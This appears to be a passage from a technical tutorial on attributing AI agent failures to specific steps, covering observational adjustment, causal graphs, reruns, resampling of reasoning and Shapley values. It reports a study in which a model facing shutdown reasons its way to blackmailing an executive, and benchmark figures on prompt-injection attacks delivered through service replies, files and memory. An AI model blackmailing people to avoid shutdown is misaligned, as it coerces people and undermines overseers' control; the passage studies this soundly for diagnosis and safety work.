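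Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, examined 15 campaigns on Facebook. In half of them, every adjustment method misestimated the effect on purchases by a factor of three. The researchers also calculated that, for some campaigns, an extra variable would have to explain more than all the existing variables combined to correct the error.

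Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, repeated the comparison with 663 experiments. In each one, Facebook withheld the adverts from a random control group, which provided a benchmark for the true effect. The researchers then tried to estimate this effect without the control group, by comparing people who had seen the adverts with people who were eligible to see them but hadn't. They had more than 5,000 variables about each person, including Facebook's estimate of how likely that person was to respond.

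They used two methods. Propensity score matching groups people by their estimated chance of seeing the advert and compares people within each group. Double machine learning models both that chance and the outcome, and corrects for errors that flexible models introduce. The table shows the median "lift", the increase in responses as a percentage of those that would have happened without the adverts.

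| Response | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Intermediate, such as adding an item to the basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Even the better method, double machine learning, gave estimates that differed significantly from the experimental results in about three-quarters of the comparisons. Adjustment helped, since these estimates were closer to the experimental results than the unadjusted figures about four times out of five. But it removed at least 80% of the error in only 20% to 42% of comparisons, depending on the kind of response.

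Gordon and colleagues think the data were more to blame than the methods. Facebook runs an auction each time it has space for an advert, and it doesn't keep all the information that determines the winner.

Advertising is an unusually hard case because its effects are small and slight differences between people can obscure them. The refund agent's approval has a far larger effect on its outcome. Engineers can also save everything an agent reads, whereas an advertising platform would struggle to store the details of billions of auctions a day. Even so, these results are a reason to doubt that adjusting an agent's logs for a few summary variables will give accurate estimates, because the researchers had thousands of variables and their typical estimates were still several times too high.

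### When the test itself creates the pattern

The choice of test cases in a benchmark can also make an event accompany failure. ActBench, a collection of agent-safety tests, contains 300 tasks and 24,000 recorded runs. Each task has a harmless version and a version that includes an attack. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, looked for the channel that delivered the successful attacks and could identify it for 266 tasks.

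Replies from online services carried 84.9% of the 9,199 successful attacks, but 225 of the 266 tasks, or 84.6%, put the attack in such a reply. Services would therefore have had about this share even if the channel made no difference, so the share alone is not a strong reason to distrust their replies. The success rate was 57.9% for attacks through service replies and 56.5% for attacks through files, memory or tool descriptions.

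When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also adjusted for the attack method and the type of risky behaviour, the odds of success were 1.15 times as high for service replies (95% interval 0.63 to 2.02). A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, so the data are compatible with a moderate effect in either direction. Adjustment could do little because only one attack method used both kinds of channel, in 195 service tasks and 12 others. The tasks also differed in ways unrelated to the attacks. In the harmless versions, agents failed 13.5% of the service tasks and 8.8% of the others. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had set minimum standards for the data before calculating any results, and when the data fell short they declared the comparison impossible to evaluate.

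Many explanations of agent failures, like the 84.9% figure, come from collecting failed runs, labeling what went wrong in each and reporting the most common label. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that a causal claim needs more evidence, normally a rerun in which the agent continues from the same state with the suspected event changed.

### Learning a causal graph from logs

Adjustment requires some prior idea of which variables influence which. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of systems with several agents, describes a line of research that tries to infer this from the logs. The result is a causal graph, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects.

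A common approach starts with a link between every pair of variables. It deletes a link if the two variables become independent once some others are held fixed, then works out the direction of the remaining links. This approach assumes that variables are independent in the data only when the structure of the true graph makes them so, not by coincidence or because one variable exactly duplicates another. The assumption is called faithfulness, and it is unrelated to faithful explanations.

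The refund agent violates this assumption. Its approval, payment, confirmation and failure always occur together, so holding any one fixed leaves no variation in the others. If the PC algorithm, a standard method of this type, takes the variables in time order, it deletes every link except the one between the confirmation and the failure, but a different order would leave a different link.

In *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) apply causal discovery to teams of language-model agents. They describe each step by features such as its technical complexity, timing and the consistency of its text. A neural network condenses information about the task and set-up into a "context vector", and the algorithm tests for independence while holding this vector fixed. It then scores each step by the strength of the paths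 from it to the failure, and by an estimate of how much a better step would have improved the outcome.

Ma and colleagues state a theorem that the algorithm recovers the true graph, given enough data, under certain assumptions. These include faithfulness and "contextual sufficiency", which amounts to assuming that the context vector captures all the confounding. Anyone who doubts those assumptions therefore has little reason to rely on the theorem.

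Ma and colleagues tested whether their method found the step that people had marked as the decisive error in Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs. The method found it in 36.2% of runs by automatically generated systems and 18.2% of runs by hand-built ones, compared with 25.5% and 7.0% for the best language-model judges they tested. The figures for their method may rest on fewer than 20 runs, because they set aside only a tenth of the benchmark for testing. Their experiments also did not compare a learned graph with a known one.

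A method can score higher on this benchmark without having a better causal model. To build the graph for whole agents, Ma and colleagues reverse the arrows that show the flow of data, because they hold that causation runs the other way. But in their own example, one agent passes bad data to another, which then fails, so the cause runs in the same direction as the data. Still, accuracy in finding the marked step was 36.2% with the reversal and 28.1% without it. Reversed arrows may help a search work backwards from a symptom, but they don't correctly describe what causes what.

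The better evidence comes from repairs. Ma and colleagues took 50 failed runs, had GPT-4o revise the step that the method identified as the cause, and ran the system again from that point. The success rate was 37.8%, compared with 15.4% without a repair and 18.3% after a random change. This intervention shows that the diagnoses were useful, but not that the causal graph made them useful, because no comparison group received repairs based on an ordinary judge's diagnosis.

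In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) learn graphs for agents that play games. For MicroRTS, a simple strategy game, experts chose variables such as the number of barracks and heavy units on each side. For every pair of variables, a statistical model estimates how raising one would change the other, with the rest held fixed. An arrow joins the pair if nearly all the estimated effects have the same sign.

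Zhang and colleagues assume no hidden confounding, on the grounds that their variables contain everything relevant about the state. This is hard to accept for MicroRTS, because the agent's input includes the position of every unit on a 16 × 16 map, which the counts leave out. A group of enemy units near the base could affect both what the agent builds and what it loses. Zhang and colleagues did deal with one confounder, the stage of the game, by adding elapsed time to the model.

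Most of their tests did not check whether the arrows were correct. In a simplified MicroRTS, the graph-based model predicted 86.0% of the agent's actions, against 80.3% for a decision tree, and building the graph took half a second, compared with 7 to 21 seconds for older methods. In a study with eight experienced players, participants answered 8 of 8 questions about the agent's next moves correctly with the graphs, and 4 of 8 without them. But a model can predict actions well using associations alone. The most relevant test was a single simulated intervention, in which the agent produced more heavy units and one of them destroyed an enemy heavy unit, as the graph had predicted. Researchers could test every arrow this way in a simulator.

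Researchers can also draw the causal graph by hand and use logs only to estimate the strength of each influence, as in *Causal explanation for reinforcement learning*. Drawing the graph by hand is often realistic for software agents, because later steps cannot affect earlier ones and the saved text shows what information each step had. A hand-drawn graph can still omit a confounder.

An engineer who controls the agent can avoid much of this difficulty by making the decision at random, as Facebook did with its control groups. If a coin toss decided which cases got a second review, the reviewed and unreviewed groups would contain about the same mix of easy and hard cases. Over enough runs, their failure rates would settle near 22.5% and 35%, even if nobody had recorded how hard any case was.

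## Changing a decision and running the sequence again

Randomising a decision in advance shows how it affects runs in general. To explain one failure, an engineer can instead restore the agent to the moment before a step, set that decision from outside, and let the agent carry on to a new outcome. Many such reruns give a distribution of outcomes, and the effect of the step is the difference between this distribution and the original result. For step k of a failed run,

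effect of step k = 1 − P(failure | earlier steps as they were, do(new decision at step k))

The 1 stands for the original run, which certainly failed. An effect of 0.4 therefore means that 40% of the reruns end well.

This definition leaves open where the new decision comes from. The engineer can pick an action at random, force one particular alternative, or draw again from the agent's own policy. The last of these is resampling, and it may produce the same action as before. On the refund run, the interventions lower the chance of failure by these amounts:

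| Step | Random action | Forced opposite | Fresh draw from the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Skipped the rules | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 2. Approved | 0.50 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 3. Paid | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| 4. Confirmed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the methods attributes the failure to the confirmation, even though the confirmation perfectly predicts failure in the log. Their scores differ most for the payment. An agent that has approved a refund always pays, so redrawing the payment step never changes the outcome and the score is 0. This means that nothing was left to decide at that step. Forcing the agent to withhold the money prevents every failure and gives a score of 1, which means that a safeguard there would work. Substituting a random action gives 0.50 because it chooses between paying and withholding with equal probability, which this agent would never do.

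The figures for the skipped look-up also include the effect of giving the agent a second chance at the approval. When the engineer redraws step 1, half the reruns look up the rules, and 30% of those fail. The other half skip the rules again, as in the original run, but only 60% of those fail, because the agent also decides afresh whether to approve. The effect of 0.55 is the average of a 0.70 reduction in the first group and a 0.40 reduction in the second, and the second reduction has nothing to do with the look-up. The forced figure of 0.70 has the same problem. Looking up the rules lowers the failure rate by 0.30 compared with reruns that skip them, and the remaining 0.40 comes from redoing the approval decision.

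### Steps where random actions do no harm

In games, reruns are cheap and random actions are easy to try. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, used them to find the steps most critical to an agent's total reward. They trained a second network, the mask, that watches the game alongside the agent. At each step the mask either lets the agent's action through or replaces it with a random different one. Training adjusts the mask to minimise

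|η(agent with mask) − η(agent alone)|

where η is the expected total reward. A mask that never interfered would achieve this trivially, so the training also favours interfering at as many steps as possible. The critical steps are those that the trained mask leaves alone. The method needs no access to the agent's policy network or value function, only its observations and the action it would take.

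In Pong, for example, while the ball is travelling towards the opponent, the agent can move its paddle at random for a few steps without changing the result. When the ball is about to reach the agent's paddle, a random move will probably lose the point. The trained mask left the agent's moves unchanged mainly when the ball was approaching the agent.

Across ten games, the masks changed the expected reward by 5.17% on average and by 14.98% at worst, so they mostly met the training objective. Cheng and colleagues then forced random actions at the 10% of steps that each method ranked as most critical. In Pong, the agent's win rate fell by 85 points with StateMask's choices and by 63 points with EDGE's. In Connect 4, the two were about equal. These attacks use the same kind of intervention as the training objective. They show that StateMask is good at finding steps where random actions hurt performance,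 but the agent may not have made a mistake at those steps. Retraining the agents from the critical steps onwards raised win rates by only 0.5 to 2.4 points in the four games with figures in the main results.

The refund agent has only two options at each step, so replacing an action with a random different one reverses it. Reversing the first decision doesn't change the failure rate, because that decision is a coin toss. Suppose the mask also reverses the approval decision and then the payment. An agent that was going to approve the refund now refuses it but pays anyway, while one that was going to refuse now approves it but withholds the money. The failure rate stays at exactly 0.45, so a mask that interferes at all four steps meets the objective perfectly, and no step counts as critical. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss steps whose effects offset each other. Such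 exact cancellation is unlikely in a game with many possible actions, but the example shows that keeping the average reward constant is a weak test of whether individual steps matter.

*MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025) later extends the method to teams and gives each agent its own mask. The agents also share lists of the states where they have already tried random actions, so they don't all explore the same ones.

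### Ranking a policy's decisions

Random substitutions can also be used to rank the states a policy visits. *Ranking Policy Decisions* (Pouget, Chockler and colleagues, 2020) adapts a technique from software testing, where a line of code is suspicious if it runs more often in failing tests than in passing ones, and applies it to states instead of lines. Whenever the agent reaches a new state, it is randomly assigned either to follow its policy there or to take a default action, such as repeating its last move. A run passes if it earns more than a set reward. For each state, Pouget and colleagues count how many runs passed and failed with the agent's own action, and how many passed and failed with the default. They then use standard formulas to turn the four counts into a score. The formulas measure only association, but confounding is not a concern because the default actions were assigned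 at random.

*Causal policy ranking* (McNamee and Chockler, 2021) replaced the formulas with an explicit causal effect, defined as the expected reward when the agent takes its chosen action in a state minus the expected reward when it takes a random action there. McNamee and Chockler expected this to be more direct and easier to interpret. In 20 small grid worlds, where an agent has to reach a goal without falling into lava, it performed about as well as the statistical ranking. This makes sense because both methods learn from runs with randomly substituted actions.

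To test a ranking, Pouget and colleagues keep the agent's own decisions only in the top-ranked states, use the default everywhere else, and check how much of the reward survives. In Pong, the agent needed its own decisions in only 21% of states to earn 90% of its usual reward, compared with 79% when the ranking was random. In Demon Attack, it needed them in only 20% of states, but it visited those states so often that it still followed its own policy in 98% of steps. In 6 of the 23 Atari games, the agent never got back to 90% of its usual reward. Pouget and colleagues blame the test runs, which missed many of the states the agent later encountered.

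A ranking of this kind describes the policy as a whole. It can show that approving refunds is an important decision for the refund agent, but not whether the approval changed the outcome of a particular run. In *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking*, Levin and Chockler (2023) score groups of similar states instead of single states, and argue that this describes importance more accurately.

### Drawing a decision again

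Shah's Causal Agent Replay lets an engineer intervene on a single run of a language-model agent by redrawing an action, forcing a different one, replacing a tool's result, editing the message history, or switching to another model from some point on. To find the step responsible for a failure, the system holds everything before step k fixed, redraws step k from the same policy, lets the agent finish many times, and reports the share of bad outcomes with a confidence interval. It also reports how often a replayed model call reproduces the original action, because hosted models can vary even with their randomness turned off. The demonstrations use imitation tools so that reruns don't send out real refunds.

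Redrawing an early step also redraws every later one. Suppose the refund agent began each run by choosing at random between "Hello" and "Hi", and the choice affected nothing that followed. Redrawing the greeting would still lower the chance of failure by 0.55, as much as redrawing the look-up does, because in both cases the agent makes all its important decisions again.

Value functions explain the tie. Rerunning from just before step k estimates the forecast at that point, V_{k−1}, so the effect of redrawing step k is 1 − V_{k−1}, which is the sum of all the value changes from step k onwards. For the look-up, this is 0.15 + 0.40 = 0.55. The greeting's own value change is 0, so its effect is also 0.55. Subtracting the next step's effect from each step's effect would recover the separate credits, 0 for the greeting and 0.15 for the look-up.

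Shah uses a different remedy, the "point of commitment", which is the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. It marks the last point at which deciding again can prevent the failure. In the refund run it is the approval, because redrawing the payment or the confirmation never helps. Shah tested the rule on an artificial three-step system in which the middle step decides the outcome, and it selected that step. When two steps cause a failure only in combination, a single point of commitment cannot represent both, so Shah also uses Shapley values to divide the credit between them.

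Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, tested the rule on a less convenient example. A retrieval step returns 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a later tool call copies the result 90% of the time and otherwise reverses it. The outcome is the average of the two. One irrelevant step comes before the retrieval, and another comes between it and the tool call. In a run where both the retrieval and the tool call gave 1, redrawing changes the average outcome as follows:

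| Step | Change in average outcome |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant first step | −0.50 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 |
| Irrelevant third step | −0.05 |
| Tool call | −0.05 |

Mahale proves that each irrelevant step ties with the step after it in every run of this system, so no number of reruns can separate the two by effect size alone. Shah's rule selected the tool call in all 60 of Mahale's runs. When Mahale instead kept the later random draws from the original run, the retrieval had the largest effect in 52 of the 60. The tool call is where the outcome became inevitable, while the retrieval is the step whose own action made the difference to the outcome. Mahale doesn't conclude that Shah's rule is wrong, but anyone who reports a cause has to state which of the two they mean.

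The rule's result also depends on how many reruns the engineer does. Suppose the refund agent withheld one in twenty of the payments it had approved. With ten reruns from the payment, the agent would most likely pay every time, and the rule would select the approval. With a thousand reruns, about fifty would end without a payment, and the rule would select the payment, although redrawing it lowers the chance of failure by only 0.05.

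A result of exactly zero also needs checking. If the policy always makes the same choice in some state, as it does with the refund agent's payment, redrawing never changes the action, and the effect is zero no matter how decisive the step is. Mahale recommends reporting how often the redrawn action differed from the original, because if it never differed, the step's influence was not measured.

Chance in later steps can also cause methods that force a correction to identify the wrong step. In *CausalFlow* (2026), a language model proposes several corrected versions of a step, and the agent continues from each one. The step scores 1 if at least one correction turns the failure into a success. With three attempts per step, the refund agent's greeting would usually score 1. Each rerun has a 55% chance of ending well whatever the greeting is, so at least one of three succeeds about 91% of the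 time. The method would be more reliable if it compared the corrected reruns with an equal number that kept the original step.

### How many steps matter

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARL*, handled chance in later steps differently. They studied agents that answer questions by searching the web, and defined a state's criticality as the standard deviation of the final reward when the agent redraws its action in that state and then takes its most likely action at every later step. This way, only the redrawn action can make the outcome vary.

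In more than half of the 294 states tested, drawn from 70 tasks, redrawing the action made almost no difference to the reward. In about 10% of them, the standard deviation of the reward was above 0.4. For a reward that is either 0 or 1, the maximum is 0.5, and 0.4 corresponds to an 80–20 split between the two results. Choosing search terms and web pages tended to matter more than reading pages or writing the answer, and the first few states tended to matter more than later ones.

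Always taking the most likely option removes the randomness, but it replaces the agent with a more predictable one. The refund agent approves only 30% of the time after looking up the rules, so it would then always refuse, and it would always approve after skipping them. The first step would appear to fully determine the outcome, with a standard deviation of 0.5, but for the real agent it changes the failure rate by only 30 percentage points.

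Shen and colleagues developed the measure for training. Because it takes a lot of computation, they substituted the agent's uncertainty about its next action, which they found is usually higher at critical states. Training only on decisions at the states selected this way used 72% fewer actions than GRPO in the longest runs, and the average score rose from 57.4 to 59.2. The substitute is less convincing as an explanation, since an agent can be very uncertain about a choice that may have little effect on the outcome, such as which greeting to use.

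Some outcomes remain undecided until the last step. *Divergent Paths* (2026) reports an experiment with AgentClinic, a benchmark in which agents diagnose simulated patients. The experiment kept the earlier steps of each run fixed and resampled only the final diagnosis, 2,000 times for each policy. The earlier steps mostly, but not entirely, determined whether the diagnosis was correct. In runs where they did not fully determine it, the result depended partly on chance at the last step, which an explanation based only on earlier decisions would omit.

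### Sentences as decisions

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the reasoning is also a run, with sentences as its steps. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) applied resampling to such reasoning. To keep the outcome uncertain, they chose ten difficult mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect solution, which averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, they had the model continue the solution 100 times from just after it and 100 times from just before it.

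Often the model simply writes the same thing again in different words. Bogdan and colleagues therefore discard continuations whose first sentence is too close in meaning to the original, S, and define

importance of S = D_KL[ p(answer | a different sentence instead of S) ‖ p(answer | S) ]

where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Both distributions come from reruns, so later luck affects them equally. An irrelevant greeting would score zero under this definition, without any special rule. The skipped look-up would score according to the difference between failure rates of 30% and 60%, which is the contrast an engineer normally wants.

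Sentences that set out a plan, or that expressed doubt and went back over earlier work, mattered most. Sentences that carried out calculations had less effect, although they were the most common kind. Calculations matter most, however, when measured with an older technique that interrupts the model after each sentence, makes it state a final answer immediately, and checks how much each sentence changes that answer.

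In one problem, for example, the model has to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first assumes four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits, which gives 20, but the correct answer is 19 because the leading zero doesn't count. In sentence 13 the model decides to convert the number to decimal first, after which it is much more likely to end with the right answer. If it has to answer straight after sentence 13, it still gets the answer wrong because it hasn't done the conversion yet. Forcing an early answer therefore attributes the improvement to the calculations that follow, even though the model would nearly always have carried them out once it had chosen the plan.

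Like the refund confirmation, a sentence in a model's written reasoning can reliably accompany an outcome while doing little to cause it. In *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), a model decided whether to interview job applicants. Sentences like "Therefore, the answer is no" accompanied a rejection 99% of the time, but their causal effect was tiny because the earlier text had already settled the decision.

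The main drawback of resampling is the amount of computation it requires. A solution of average length needs more than 14,000 continuations, many of them thousands of words long. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) proposes AttriCoT, a method that requires much less computation and generates no new text. It deletes one sentence at a time from a finished piece of reasoning and calculates how much less probable the model's original wording of each later sentence becomes. A linear model then turns these changes into a score for every pair of sentences. AttriCoT needs about one pass through the reasoning model per sentence.

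To evaluate the importance scores, Wei and colleagues delete the sentences ranked as most important for a later sentence, up to 20% of the preceding text, and record how far the later sentence's probability falls. A method's result is the area under the curve of this fall as more text is deleted, so higher is better. On school mathematics problems with one of the four models, AttriCoT scored 231. A method from *Thought Anchors* that hides sentences from the model's attention scored 196, and the best result from asking a language model to rank the sentences was 136. AttriCoT beat the hiding method in 19 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, sometimes narrowly. The evaluation somewhat favours AttriCoT because both work by deleting sentences. Wei and colleagues did not compare AttriCoT with resampling, which they consider to address a different kind of question.

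Resampling measures whether the model would have reached another answer, while AttriCoT measures how strongly the existing text depends on its earlier parts. In the refund run, deleting the record of the payment would make the confirmation far less probable, so AttriCoT would correctly find a strong link between them, but that link doesn't explain why the money was sent.

### Situations the policy never meets

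A common objection to random and forced actions is that they put the agent in situations it would never have reached by itself. Its behaviour there may be erratic, and the measured effect then mixes the importance of the step with the agent's ability to handle unfamiliar situations. Pouget and colleagues note that their substitutions can lead to unfamiliar states, but they count this as an advantage because it shows how the policy behaves there. They also found that using random actions as the default, instead of repeating the last move, changed the results by 10% or less in most games. This suggests that the choice of default has little effect in most games, but it doesn't answer the objection, because both defaults can lead to states that the policy would avoid.

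Experiments on language models support the objection. Macar and colleagues used a scenario in which an AI system learns from company emails that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut it down. They took reasoning that led to blackmail and inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or alternative options. Sentences that were handwritten, or taken from other models or from the same model in another context, hardly changed the rate of blackmail. The researchers then had the model itself generate many possible next sentences at the same point, and kept those that expressed the intended idea. These sentences had much larger effects, and for some of the ideas blackmail stopped completely.

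Handwritten sentences changed the plan in the text immediately after them about 65% of the time, nearly as often as the model's own sentences did (67%). So the model did respond to them, and presumably later returned to its original plan. An engineer who relied on handwritten edits would wrongly conclude that doubts have little influence on the model's decisions.

Mahale rejects deleting steps for a similar reason, since the agent would not have produced a run with steps missing. AttriCoT is open to this criticism because its deletions leave reasoning that refers to deleted sentences. Part of the fall in probability may come from this incoherence.

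Resampling avoids unfamiliar situations, but a model can restore what the resampling removed. If it drops an idea in one sentence, it may express the same idea later, which makes the original sentence look unimportant. Macar and colleagues therefore resample again each time the idea returns, and count how many rounds it takes until the idea stays away. Before this correction, all kinds of sentences in the blackmail scenario seemed about equally important. Afterwards, sentences that formed a plan stood out. Statements about the model's own survival disappeared after about one to four rounds, and removing them had almost no effect on the decision. This is evidence against self-preservation as the reason for the blackmail. However, Macar and colleagues point out that the written reasoning may not reflect everything that happens inside the model.

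Forcing an action also makes sense when an engineer plans to do the same in real use, by blocking payments or making the look-up compulsory, because the engineer needs to find out how the agent reacts. The effect of 1 in the table assumes that the agent does not respond to the block, but a real language model might try the payment again when an approved refund fails to go out. Resampling from the original agent cannot reveal this, because that agent never withholds a payment after approving it, so the situation does not arise until someone installs the block.

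## Dividing one outcome among several decisions

Intervening on one step at a time gives confusing results when a failure requires two mistakes. Suppose a refund goes out only if one agent approves it and a second signs it off, and each wrongly agrees to 30% of invalid requests, independently of the other. The company pays 9% of invalid requests. In a run where both wrongly agreed, forcing either agent to refuse would have prevented the payment, so each decision has an effect of 1. The two effects add up to 2, although there was only one failure.

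The effects still don't add up to the failure if the decisions are redrawn instead of forced. Redrawing the approval while keeping the sign-off prevents the payment 70% of the time, and so does redrawing the sign-off while keeping the approval. These effects add up to 1.40, but the failure, which was certain once both had agreed, is only 0.91 above its usual rate of 0.09. Measuring each mistake against that usual rate gives a total that is too low. Keeping one mistake and redrawing the other decision raises the failure rate from 0.09 to 0.30, so each mistake adds 0.21, for a total of 0.42. The two totals differ because a mistake has a larger effect when the other one is already in place.

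The most common solution is to average the two cases. Each mistake gets (0.70 + 0.21) / 2 = 0.455, and the two shares add up to 0.91.

### The Shapley value

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced this kind of average in 1953, as a way to divide a joint payoff among cooperating players. A function v gives the payoff for every possible group of players. The players join one at a time, and each contributes the amount by which the payoff changes when they join. A player's Shapley value is their average contribution over all the orders in which the players could join:

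φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of players, and the sum runs over every group S that doesn't include player i. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, give the example of a parliament where two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties make a majority, so all three have a Shapley value of one third.

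Shapley proved that no other formula satisfies all four of the following conditions, or axioms. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the difference between the payoff with everyone and the payoff with no one. Nullity gives a share of zero to a player who never changes any group's payoff. Symmetry gives equal shares to two players who would add the same amount to every group. Linearity means that if the payoff is a sum of two scores, such as money lost and time wasted, each player's share is the sum of their shares of the two scores.

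In a run, the steps can be the players. Shah defines v(S) as the probability of failure when the steps in S stay as they happened and the agent redraws the rest. With the first two steps of the refund run as players, the values are:

| Steps kept as they happened | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.45 |
| Skipped look-up | 0.60 |
| Approval | 1 |
| Both | 1 |

The skipped look-up adds 0.15 to the failure rate if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so its share is the average, 0.075. The approval adds 0.55 if it joins first and 0.40 if it joins second, so its share is 0.475. The irrelevant greeting, which seemed as important as the look-up when redrawn by itself, would get zero, because keeping it never changes the failure rate.

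Shah tested the method on an artificial three-step system that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. The true total is 0.91, as in the example with two agents, so the correct shares are 0.455, 0.455 and 0. The method estimated 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, summing to 0.909, whereas redrawing single steps over-counted. This is good evidence that the program computes Shapley values correctly, but a test of this kind can't show whether they are the right way to divide the blame.

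The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of steps. Fifty steps form more than 10¹⁵ groups, so Shah samples random orders and pairs each with its reverse to reduce noise. The system also reruns the agent whenever a group recurs, because reusing old results would hide the variation between runs and make the confidence intervals too narrow. *llmSHAP* (2025), which applies Shapley values to the inputs of language models, notes that reusing results reduces computation and guarantees that the axioms hold, while repeated sampling makes the estimates more stable.

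### Steps that only carry out a decision

The payment follows automatically from the approval, but it is still a step in the record. Counting it as a third player changes the shares to 0.05 for the skipped look-up, 0.25 for the approval and 0.25 for the payment. The approval's share almost halves, although the agent and the run are the same. Logging the payment as two automatic tool calls would reduce the approval's share to 0.17. An engineer could therefore make any decision look minor by recording its consequences in enough detail.

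The symmetry axiom requires equal shares for the approval and the payment, because keeping either one makes failure certain, whatever else stays in place. Equal shares would be fair if every step where a safeguard could have worked deserved blame, but *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with this reasoning. The driver of a bank's money transporter has a large influence on the bank's revenue in this sense, because the driver could steal the money, yet someone explaining last year's revenue would not normally mention the driver.

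Their alternative divides the outcome among the steps' random inputs instead of the steps themselves. If a train is late only because it waited for another train, it has added no delay of its own and gets no share. The refund agent's payment involves no chance, so it would get nothing, and Janzing and colleagues prove that inserting such a step leaves the other shares unchanged. The shares still depend partly on how a run is divided into steps, because merging two steps that both involve chance can still change the share of a third. The method also measures how much each step contributes to variation across runs, which is less specific than explaining one failure.

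### Shares that respect the order of events

The ordinary Shapley value includes orderings in which the payment is added before the approval. To evaluate one of these, an engineer has to keep the payment and resample the approval, so the agent sometimes refuses a refund and then pays it anyway. Like forced actions, this can put an agent in situations it would never reach by itself, such as calling a tool with an order number it never looked up in the new run.

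Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, give up symmetry and let some orders count more than others. The other three axioms still hold. If only the order in which the steps happened counts, the share of step t is

v(steps 1 to t) − v(steps 1 to t − 1)

For the refund run, this gives 0.15 to the skipped look-up, 0.40 to the approval and nothing to the payment. These numbers match the changes in the forecast, so credit from a value function is a Shapley value that uses a single order. Every rerun continues from a state the original run reached, and a run of n steps needs only n + 1 values of v. Reversing the order gives the whole 0.55 to the payment.

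*Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) explains the difference in terms of interactions, where the combined effect of two causes differs from the sum of their separate effects. The skipped look-up alone adds 0.15 and the approval alone adds 0.55, but together they add only 0.55, so their effects overlap by 0.15. The ordinary Shapley value subtracts half of the overlap from each step's share, while the time-ordered version subtracts all of it from the approval's share.

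*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) suggests that the better choice may depend on the context. It cites research suggesting that people tend to blame the root cause when events form a chain in time, which favours the time-ordered version. But it also shows a drawback of dropping symmetry, with an example that also applies to an agent. Suppose an agent tosses a coin to choose the currency of an invoice, later tosses another to choose the currency of the payment, and fails if the two differ. Neither choice affects the other, so they differ only in timing, and the ordinary shares are 0.25 each. The time-ordered version gives the first choice nothing and the second 0.50, because the chance of failure is still one half after the first toss.

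Dividing credit in time order also favours early steps when several steps carry the same information. Frye and colleagues trained a network to recognise epileptic seizures from one-second recordings of brain activity, each with 178 time-steps. Most seizures last far longer than a second, so no part of the recording is systematically more informative than another. Yet the time-ordered shares fell about a hundredfold after the first 25 steps. These shares correctly show that later steps add little once the earlier ones are known, but they aren't evidence that something special happened at the beginning.

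For an agent's run, the time-ordered version seems the better default because it avoids impossible combinations and isn't affected by automatic consequences. The currency example shows why it helps to calculate the ordinary shares as well when two decisions may have caused a failure only in combination.

### What an absent step means

All these shares also depend on what replaces the steps that aren't held fixed. The agent can redraw those steps, but an engineer might prefer to compare the run with another standard of behaviour. The table shows the ordinary Shapley values for the refund run under four standards, with the first two steps as players.

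| What replaces an absent step | Skipped look-up | Approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh draw from the agent's policy | 0.075 | 0.475 | 0.55 |
| A coin toss | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A compulsory look-up, but the agent's own choice on approval | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| A compulsory look-up and a compulsory refusal | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last row describes perfect behaviour. By that standard, the skipped look-up was harmless, because a perfect agent would have refused the refund anyway. The third row suits a company that expects its agents to look up the rules and wants to know how much harm skipping the look-up did.

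Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, show the same dependence in a small game where an agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They divided credit among the 13 steps of a perfect run. When they compared the run with random behaviour, the steps got similar credit until the door was open, because one wrong move would usually ruin the run. Credit then declined, because even a random agent might reach the goal by chance from there. When they compared the run with an agent that heads straight for the goal and ignores walls, the steps after the door got almost no credit, since that agent would have taken them too. The credit went to fetching the key, opening the door and the moves in the first room that the other agent would not have made.

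"Absent" can also mean that the step is withheld from a predictor. Then v(S) is the failure rate among logged runs that match the original in the steps S. With all four steps of the refund run as players, the skipped look-up gets 0.04, and the approval, the payment and the confirmation get 0.17 each, even though the confirmation causes nothing. When the agent redraws absent steps instead, the confirmation gets zero. Both calculations satisfy all four axioms, so the axioms don't prevent us from mistaking association for causation. Heskes and colleagues avoid this mistake by defining v with the do-operator.

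### Predictions, behaviour and performance

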